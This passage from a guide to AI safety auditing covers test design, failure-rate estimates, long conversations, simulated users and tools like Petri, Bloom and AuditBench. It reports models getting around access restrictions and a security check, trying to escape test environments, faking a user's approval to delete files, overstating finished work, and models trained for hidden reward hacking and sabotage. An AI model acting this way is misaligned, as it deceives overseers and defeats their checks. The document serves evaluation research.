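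Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure, it rose as the inputs became more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it rose as they became more evenly balanced between categories. Ren and colleagues therefore see some use for it in checking simple diversity. The models they tested were old and small, with at most seven billion parameters, and larger models need more compute for the calculation.

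Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with safety, and that counting them all hides the ones that do. Their method runs a small set of harmful prompts through the model and finds the main directions in which its activations vary. It treats these directions as safety concepts and measures how strongly each test prompt activates them, separately and in combination. They want the measure to rise when testers add prompts that can get past a model's safeguards, but not when they add harmless prompts or rewordings. In their experiments, RACC did this better than neuron coverage.

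RACC requires access to the model's internals, which most outside auditors lack. It also depends on the harmful prompts that testers start with, so it may miss kinds of harm absent from that set. It would help little with the health chatbot's missed emergencies, because a message describing a heavy left arm is not a harmful prompt.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) starts from written requirements instead. Suppose the health chatbot's instructions include "ask what other medicines the user takes". The method measures how unlikely a test is under a language model given all the instructions, then measures again with the model's attention to that instruction increased. If the test becomes likelier by a large enough margin, it counts as covering the instruction. An auditor could use this to find instructions that no test covers. The method measures only whether a test is relevant to an instruction,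 so a grader still has to decide whether the chatbot followed it.

### Estimating what the audit has not seen

All these measures need a list of things to cover, and nobody can list the kinds of failure that no one has thought of. An auditor can still estimate how often they occur. Ecologists do this with species. If many of the species in a survey of a rain forest turned up only once, the survey has probably missed a lot of others. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing, including the Good–Turing estimate:

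chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. This works because a test picked at random has a type not found in the other tests only if that type appeared once, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 random health conversations and finds 63 failures of 12 types, with no more than one failure in each conversation. The missing warning accounts for 40 of them. Three types appear twice (f₂ = 3) and five appear once (f₁ = 5). The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, which amounts to about 2,500 conversations a month. A related formula called Chao1 estimates the number of types not yet seen as f₁²/(2f₂) = 25/6, or about four, which ecologists generally treat as a minimum. The missed emergency could easily be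 one of the four, since 2,000 random conversations have an 82% chance of including no missed emergencies.

A sample this small gives only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(80)/n). For 2,000 conversations that is 11 percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The guarantee has to hold for every possible population, so the error is usually much smaller than this limit. A common approximation puts the margin of error in this example at about 0.3 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or more than double the estimate.

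Böhme tested the approach on fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to look for crashes. In one run on software that reads images, 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about seven in a million. After 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate was below one in a million. The run had produced no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new path, so Böhme could use the same figure as an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

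This argument is less useful for a random sample of conversations. If the auditor finds no failures in 2,000 conversations, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 0.15%. Sorting the same conversations into types of ordinary behavior might produce 40 types that each appear once, which would give a weaker limit of 2%. The Good–Turing estimate is most helpful when the auditor has found several types of failure and wants to know whether to expect more.

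The estimate assumes that the tests are independent draws from one population. Fuzzers break this assumption because they build new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting results. Böhme found that the estimates were still generally reliable and improved as the run went on, with some exceptions. Ten minutes into the run on the image software, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method forecast that coverage would reach 71.7% in another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. An auditor who follows leads can expect similar jumps. The estimate also covers only the kinds of input that the tester could have produced.

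In Böhme's work, software can identify a path automatically, but in an audit a person or a model has to decide what counts as a type of failure. If the grader in the example had treated two of the five single failures as the same type, f₁ would have fallen to three and the estimate to 0.15%. Splitting the 40 missing warnings by medicine could make the estimate several times higher. The auditor should therefore write the rules for sorting failures before reading the conversations, and have a second person sort them independently to see how much the estimate changes.

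## Choosing how long each interaction runs

An audit can cover every pair of conditions and still miss the health chatbot's contradictions if its conversations are too short. A failure may need a long interaction for three reasons:

- More turns give it more chances to occur. A chatbot that invents a side effect in one answer in 1,000 is more likely to do so in a conversation of forty answers than in one of four.
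- Earlier messages change the model's behavior. A user may wear the model down, or mention something that the model has lost track of thirty messages later.
- The harmful step comes late in the task. A chatbot that asks about weight, age and other medicines before recommending a dose can't recommend the wrong one in its first answer.

If every answer carries the same risk of failure regardless of what came before it, long conversations have no advantage. At a risk of 0.1% per answer, 2,000 answers have an 86% chance of including a failure, whether they come from 2,000 conversations or 20. Short conversations are then the better choice because they cost less and cover more situations. Longer conversations are worth the extra cost when a failure depends on context that builds up or when the harmful step comes late.

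### Dividing 2,000 messages between conversations

Suppose a failure can occur only after turn 20, and each later turn has a 0.5% chance of producing it. The auditor can send 2,000 user messages and starts each conversation from a different scenario.

| Conversations | Turns in each | Detection probability if every scenario is susceptible | Detection probability if 5% of scenarios are susceptible |
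|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 21% |
| 20 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 28% |
| 10 | 200 | Over 99.9% | 26% |

For M conversations of T turns each, with T above 20, the formula for the last column is

1 − [1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.995^(T − 20))]^M

The failure can't happen in half the turns of a 40-turn conversation, compared with a tenth of the turns of a 200-turn conversation. With the 200-turn conversations, however, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten scenarios is susceptible, so the detection probability could not exceed 40% no matter how long they ran. The best length here is about 100 turns. Even at that length, a 95% detection probability takes 180 conversations, or 18,000 messages.

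Messages late in a conversation also cost more, because the model reads the whole conversation before each answer. If all messages are equally long, 20 conversations of 100 turns require about 2.5 times as much reading as 50 conversations of 40 turns. If reading were the only cost, the budget for those 50 conversations would buy only eight of 100 turns, and the detection probability would fall from 21% to 12%. Providers can reduce the difference by reusing text the model has already processed.

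Long conversations are also less informative for estimating a failure rate, because failures cluster within them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines 6,237 chatbot answers from 705 conversations and reports that a risky behavior in one answer made the same behavior more likely in the next. The formula for effective sample size applies to turns too, with turns in place of repeated answers. If ρ is 0.1, 400 conversations of five turns are equivalent to about 1,430 independent answers, and 50 conversations of 40 turns to about 410.

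### What happens as conversations get longer

An auditor rarely knows in advance how long an interaction must run before a failure becomes possible, so experiments that vary the length are a useful guide. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A second language model played a user who was sure of a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and argued for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapsed" if it stated the claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows, for each group of 100 questions, the share on which each model had collapsed.

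| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the benchmark that SPINE extends, stops at five turns. At that length, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in on stereotypes and looked clearly better than Claude Sonnet 5, but by turn 25 they were almost level. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the answers, which may have biased its own score.

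These totals would rise with length even if the pressure had no cumulative effect, because a conversation that has collapsed stays in the count. A better test is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each period. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, 27% of the conversations that survived turn 5 collapsed in the next five turns, followed by 15%, 11% and 17% of the survivors in later periods. The risk did not grow, so the results are consistent with the model just having more chances to give in, and with some questions being easier to defend than others.

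Other experiments offer better evidence that earlier messages matter. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the length at 21 turns and changed only where the important information appeared. A scripted user asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and also gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs came either together in the last message or one at a time, every fifth turn. Three mental health support workers helped design the nine scenarios, and two of them set the minimum acceptable response to each. The table shows how often the final answer met that standard.

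| Model | All five signs in the last message | Signs spread over 21 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

An auditor could therefore run a long conversation and still miss the problem if the worrying message comes only at the end. The support workers' expectations were only slightly lower when the signs were spread out. But the judge saw only the last turn, so a model got no credit for urging the user to get help at turn 16. The sample was also narrow, with nine scenarios built on one everyday conversation, although there were at least 270 conversations per model for each way of presenting the signs.

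Peart and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kalinich and others that did vary conversation length. The researchers inserted statements that did or did not express suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models detected the suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared.

Models also do worse on ordinary tasks when they get instructions gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions emerged over several turns than when the model got them all at once. The paper concludes that models that go wrong early do not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants.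 *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes training small models to recover 92–100% of their single-turn performance, but says that even frontier models still have the problem. Under either explanation, an auditor who gives the model everything in one message will miss this drop in performance.

Users' own theories are a particular concern with health chatbots. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when users kept raising alternative explanations, models became less committed to their first position and worse at recognizing a correct suggestion. Someone with chest pain who keeps proposing indigestion may eventually get the chatbot to agree.

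### Company statements and contrary evidence

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for risks that emerge over time.

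The 3% that Peart and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 does not necessarily contradict these reports. They tested the model through the programming interface, with no system prompt and with reasoning turned off, and none of their five signs amounted to a crisis by itself. A company's figure for "long conversations" means little unless the company also reports how long the conversations were and how openly the users described their problems.

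Anthropic published results from three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm in December 2025. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Real conversations, continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

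The tests used different situations, so length alone may not explain the lower scores. But an auditor who used only single messages would have found almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and its successors.

Some models hold firm or become more cautious. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated conversation in which the model's warnings grew stronger as the user became more delusional, until at turn 12 it told the user in capital letters to call emergency services. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), one open model was 16% as likely to invite an at-risk user to keep talking after seven turns as it was on the first. An auditor could count this drop as a failure or as proper caution, depending on the standard written down beforehand.

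The main evidence against simulating long conversations is the early finding by Williams and colleagues that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they replayed real conversations, which already included earlier messages. The finding therefore suggests only that, when those messages are kept, one new answer may be enough to estimate the rates of fairly common failures in ordinary chats.

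### Taking length from real conversations

Replaying real conversations, as in deployment simulation, lets an auditor test late turns without simulating the early ones. In the earlier example, generating one new answer in each of 2,000 different conversations already past turn 20 would give a 39% chance of producing the failure at least once, even if only 5% of scenarios were susceptible. The best simulated design had a 28% chance. Replaying does better because every answer comes after turn 20 and from a new scenario.

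Long conversations are rare, so the auditor should sample them separately. Among 300 random conversations with the health chatbot, only about 15 would pass the tenth turn, and the chance of finding a contradiction would be about 26%. Reading 149 conversations that pass the tenth turn would raise the chance to 95%. If the auditor uses a replay that generates only one answer per conversation, the same chance would require more conversations. It would take about 750 if long conversations average five answers after the tenth turn and a contradiction affects just one.

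*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length by replaying chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models answered each user message in excerpts of up to 20 messages. When the 350 messages before an excerpt were added, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After accounting for similar behavior in the chatbot's earlier answers, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

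In a replay, however, another model usually wrote the earlier answers. Anthropic's third test used conversations with older Claude models, so it measured whether a newer model could recover from their mistakes. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 recovered only 10% of the time, although it did well in simulated conversations it had conducted from the start. Moore and colleagues note that a new model might never reach such a point by itself.

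Deliberately choosing bad conversations also makes replay results harder to interpret. GPT-4o had written most of the original answers in *DelusionEval*, and 86.2% of the originals showed delusional behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its answers did. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations, but the replay also lacked the original product's system prompt and memory.

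Some providers now restrict replays that include a model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if anyone has changed the messages that came before a piece of reasoning. An auditor can still move a warning sign from turn 6 to turn 21 if they leave out the affected reasoning, but the model then answers without that reasoning.

### Errors that a simulated user brings

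When no suitable conversations exist, auditors have to simulate the user. A fixed script makes comparisons fair by sending every model the same messages, but it can't respond to what the model says. When a model in Peart and colleagues' study asked the user how they were feeling, the next message was about the everyday task. A language model can respond, but the results then depend on how it plays the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of false facts within five turns of a fixed script and on 50% when the simulated user adapted. When a weaker model played the user, the collapse rate at 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%.

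*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages, but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated users. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help, and instructions meant to make one simulated user more realistic made it less realistic overall.

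Giving information too early is probably the worst of these faults for a safety audit. A simulated patient who lists every symptom in one clear message reproduces the conditions under which models did best in Peart and colleagues' experiment. Simulated users can also be too harsh. Tang and colleagues told theirs never to concede and to bring a new argument every turn. Few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the results measure how well a model resists pressure, not how often it gives in during ordinary use.

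*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and they exposed different failures than human users did. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions.

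### Agents that work for hours

A coding agent might call tools hundreds of times in response to one user message. If auditors count only user messages, this is a single-turn test. An audit of an agent should therefore report the number of user messages, the number of tool calls and the running time, and its limits on each should match real use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that illustrates all three reasons for long runs. A user asked an internal model to work on a public benchmark and share the results only on Slack. The model had to produce results before it could publish them, so the harmful step came late. It then spent about an hour looking for a way around its access restrictions, which earlier models had given up on doing, and posted the results publicly. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions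 during long runs. An audit that stopped each run after 30 minutes of such attempts would have recorded no failure.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behavior, and the company paused access to the model. In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. A grader who examines one action at a time could pass every step.

Long runs cost more, so an auditor can afford fewer of them. If each run costs $20, the 299 clean runs needed to put the failure rate below 1% cost about $6,000. If each run is ten times as long and costs ten times as much, the total is about $60,000. When the harmful step comes late, the auditor can save the files and conversation shortly before it and continue from there many times. If the risky part is the last 25 of 200 steps, each continuation takes an eighth as many steps as a full run. But continuations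 from one saved point share a history, so the auditor should save points from many tasks.

The auditor also has to choose what the tools connect to. A language model can imitate the tools' responses convincingly if it has records of an earlier session, but Williams and colleagues note that those records help less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a serious weakness because a new kind of failure may well begin on an unfamiliar path. The imitation should also include broken connections and other faults, since unexpected ones often lead to misbehavior. A working copy of the real system responds more accurately, but the auditor then has to keep the agent inside it, and OpenAI's model found a way out in about an hour.

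## Running an adversarial investigation

In a deep adversarial audit, the auditor chooses each query after seeing what the system did with the last one, so nobody can write the full list in advance. The auditor can still fix the order of the work. Suppose an auditor is examining the health chatbot and doesn't yet know about the missed emergencies:

1. Write hypotheses. The auditor lists 40 failures that seem possible, with the evidence that would count for or against each. Complaints, incidents at other companies and the chatbot's own instructions all suggest entries. One is that the chatbot reassures people who need an ambulance.
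2. Probe widely. The auditor tries five queries for each hypothesis and notes anything odd, even if it is not a failure.
3. Follow leads. A user mentions a heavy arm, and the chatbot suggests a better pillow. The auditor changes the symptom, the user's age and the tone, and notices that the worst answers come when users offer a harmless explanation of their own.
4. Reproduce the finding. The auditor sends the worst query 20 more times, each in a new conversation, and three of the answers are failures.
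5. Measure how often it recurs. A doctor who has not seen the earlier answers writes 300 new queries of the same kind, and the chatbot fails on 15.
6. Look for an innocent explanation, such as a symptom that most doctors would not treat as urgent.

Three failures in 20 answers show that the first bad answer was not a fluke, and put the failure probability for that query between 3% and 38%. The original answer is not counted among the 20 because the auditor chose the query for having failed. If all 20 answers had been safe, the auditor should still have kept the lead open, since a query that fails 5% of the time will produce 20 safe answers in a row 36% of the time.

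The doctor's queries give a rate of 5% for this kind of message. If 0.2% of real logged conversations are of this kind, and the doctor's queries resemble them, the rate across all real conversations is about one in 10,000.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate much of the early work. A researcher writes "seeds", which are plain-language instructions, each describing a situation to try. An investigator agent turns each seed into a conversation, playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different message. A judge model then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, and people read the most worrying ones.

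*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that starts from a single behavior the researcher already wants to measure. One model expands the researcher's description of the behavior, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools in each. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

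| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding unexpected behavior | Measuring a known behavior |
| Scenarios | 181 seeds in the January 2026 version | 100 per set in the published tests, written by a model |
| Turns | Several, with the option of going back | One or more, until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches a set limit |
| Repeats in published tests | Each seed once with each of two investigator models | Three sets of 100 for each model and behavior |
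| Main output | Transcripts to read | A rate |

A model wrote Bloom's scenarios to provoke the behavior, so Bloom's rate does not measure how often the behavior occurs in real use. The rate also depends on the turn limit. Petri's average scores are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that they are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds could plausibly produce the behavior. Adding 100 seeds about tax returns would lower a model's average score for helping to make weapons, even though the model had not changed.

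Repeats are most useful for scenarios that produce the behavior only some of the time. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores varied a lot for these scenarios but were steady for those that nearly always or nearly never produced the behavior. Researchers can also have Bloom write ten scenarios with four variations on each, instead of 50 separate ones. By the formula for effective sample size, if ρ is 0.5, those 50 conversations provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones.

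The choice of investigator can change the result even when the scenarios stay the same. Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become more excitable as a conversation went on. It scored about six points higher than the normal model with most investigators, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 was the investigator, so an auditor using GPT-5 could easily have missed the behavior.

Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri and handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results will look more neutral. Auditors usually search with Petri first, then use Bloom to measure what they find.

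### Looking for an innocent explanation

An auditor can reproduce a failure and still misunderstand it. The best check is to change one detail at a time and see which change makes the behavior disappear.

Anthropic did this after its first Petri tests, in which several models doing routine work at invented companies found evidence of wrongdoing and reported it unprompted. The researchers then removed one element of the story at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently generally reduced whistleblowing most, and it was also less common when the company's leaders were not involved. But some models reported plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than any consistent wish to prevent harm. If so, the behavior is still a fault, but developers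 would need to fix it differently.

A comparison model also helps an auditor avoid attributing a behavior to the wrong cause. Gupta and colleagues instructed ten models to behave in odd ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The exception was a model told to promote itself. It did so about as often without the instructions, so an auditor who had tested only the instructed version would have wrongly blamed the instructions.

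The severity of a finding sometimes depends more on the explanation for the behavior than on the behavior itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes an incident at an outside testing partner. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment the partner had set up. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had used a tool the partner gave it, had not hidden its actions, and had not changed anything outside the test. Developers have an interest in judging such incidents mildly, but the partner also called this one a borderline case.

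For the health chatbot, the auditor could show the 15 failed queries to several doctors, without the chatbot's answers, and ask how urgent each one is. If the doctors would also have told five of the users to wait, ten failures remain and the failure rate is 3.3%. The doctors should also review some of the passed queries, or the correction can only lower the rate.

### How often investigators find a planted behavior

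Measuring how good an investigation is requires knowing the right answer, so researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and challenge auditors to find it. Marks and others ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and then trained further to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four blinded human teams found the objective. In another game, run by Taylor and others, auditors who saw only outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

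Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams cannot repeat the investigation to narrow that range, because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by using an investigator agent, which starts each run with no memory of previous runs.

The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of teaching each behavior, and two ways of training the model not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. In each run, the agent wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior. This standard is generous because a developer who received ten guesses would have to investigate them all.

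| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Other ways of prompting, which it had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made the difference. Without it, the agent had access to the same methods and did no better than with chat alone.

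The agent's 35.5% average combines very different success rates for different behaviors. It found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, because that showed up in ordinary answers, but on one model it found opposition to AI regulation in only one run of 16. An agent that always found five of the 14 behaviors and never found the other nine would score 35.7%. Running it again would add nothing, so an auditor would need a different method to find the other nine.

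In one case, for example, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so the agent saw nothing unusual unless it claimed to be from Anthropic. One helper tool had the model write sample user messages, some of which mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent followed that lead and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with this behavior.

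Those tools did better on the model that opposed AI regulation. One that breaks activations down into recognizable topics raised the agent's success from one of 16 runs to eight, and another that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Two of the helper tools, which used only outputs, raised it to 15. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across all the models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was about four percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone.

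The models hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training. They confessed only about 1% of the time when asked directly. The agent's average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Of the 12 additions to ordinary chat, nine lowered its success rate, and the best raised it by 2.1 points.

### What Petri's scenarios found and missed

*AuditBench* gave the agent summaries of the 50 most alarming transcripts from 106 of Petri's default seeds. The summaries helped the agent recognize models that agreed with mistaken users, raising its success from 17 of 64 runs with chat alone to 41. Petri's longer conversations brought out this behavior more reliably than single messages did. But the agent's success with the animal welfare models fell from 60 runs to 37.

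Sheshadri and colleagues note that most of the default seeds give the model a chance to commit sabotage, but few of the planted behaviors were related to sabotage. Agents that read the summaries also sent about a third as many test messages of their own as agents that didn't. In half of these runs, the agents used those messages to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised.

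An auditor of the health chatbot would have the same problem with the default seeds. Sabotage is an unlikely fault in a product that answers questions about medicines, so the auditor should write seeds from the hypotheses in the first step. *Petri 2.0* recommends drafting many seeds, removing the redundant ones and reading the transcripts to check that the investigator carried out each seed as intended.

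### Why useful evidence went unused

Agents often failed even when a tool could have given them the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

Agents neglected their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one prompting method, the agent never tried it. Agents found certain behaviors in about 15% of runs with that method, even though the version with a helper model revealed the same behaviors reliably. A human auditor could avoid this mistake by planning a minimum number of uses for each tool.

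The agents also followed false leads. The honesty tool often elicited false confessions of misalignment from models, and the agents then spent their remaining effort investigating them.

The last problem was that the agent failed to draw the right conclusions from its evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internals gave the agent a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries accurately described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent reported it as sycophancy.

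*AuditBench* may make auditing look easier than it is. Researchers trained in each behavior deliberately and narrowly, which tends to leave readable traces in a model's internals. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The benchmark may also make auditing look harder in other ways, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models and the agent got no credit for finding real faults that the original model already had. All the main results come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Because every model had a planted behavior, the experiment did not measure how often the agent would falsely flag a normal one.

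### A blind test of Anthropic's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

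He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. One benign model had given a clearly false report while monitoring another system, but he looked for further examples of clear sabotage, found none, and so did not accuse it.

The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the judge had scored and summarized the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the overall report left them out and the average scores looked normal. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, for example, the average is 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, especially those marked as bizarre.

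An auditor should therefore read the worst transcripts as well as the averages. The test does not show that the audit would catch a model that hides its intentions, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide theirs, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. However, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated scores alone would have revealed all three saboteurs in a comparison with a released model.

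### Automated audits before a release

By September 2026, the audits had grown. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Each investigation could include dozens of separate conversations, and in some the model worked with real tools on isolated computers. A judge model scored every transcript on several dozen qualities, and people reviewed hundreds of transcripts from the wider alignment assessment.

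Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it could not check. It ignored explicit instructions less often than earlier models and was less likely to say it had finished work it had not done. When a task was impossible inside its closed environment, it sometimes tried to escape, but did not succeed during the audit.

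The audit also showed that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around a required human approval. Anthropic found real examples when it monitored its own staff's use. In one, a check required the user's approval before the model could delete something, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses involved such workarounds. The audit could compare this tendency between models, but monitoring was needed to measure how often it occurred in staff use.

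Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. When it had Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment, the model objected that the list did not mention the limited coverage of some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of investigations would be enough to describe them well. For example, if a behavior appears in one investigation in 100,000, 4,100 investigations have a 4% chance of including it.

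Apollo Research made the opposite choice. It ran GPT-6 Astra on one research task 10,000 times, which gave a precise failure rate for that task but no information about other situations.

### What a clean result means

One reproducible failure proves that the system can fail that way, however the auditor found it. An investigation that finds no failures is harder to interpret. If 4,100 random conversations contained no failures, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.07% on the failure rate. An auditor can't calculate the same limit from 4,100 clean investigations, because the scenarios did not come from real use and the investigator adapted its messages as it went. Adaptive searches can support an estimate of the failure rate only if the auditor designs them to do so.

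The value of a clean result depends on how likely the same investigation would have been to find the failure if it were there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and suppose the investigator never accuses a normal model. If the investigator finds such behaviors with probability s, then after a clean result the chance that the model has one is

0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8]

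The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance that a model has a hidden behavior from 20% to about 3%. At the 22.2% average on the hardest models, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 16%. An auditor of a new model does not know which rate is closer to the truth.

A clean result is also uninformative if the model never had an opportunity to fail. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models recognized the tests less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. But some of the models tested also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Based on the transcripts, Anthropic thought this was likely because the temptation now came later and among more ordinary material, so the models sometimes missed it. If a model doesn't open the email containing the temptation in 40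 of 100 runs, only the other 60 count as tests. Trying each scenario on an older model that misbehaves more readily is a useful way to check that the scenario can produce the failure.

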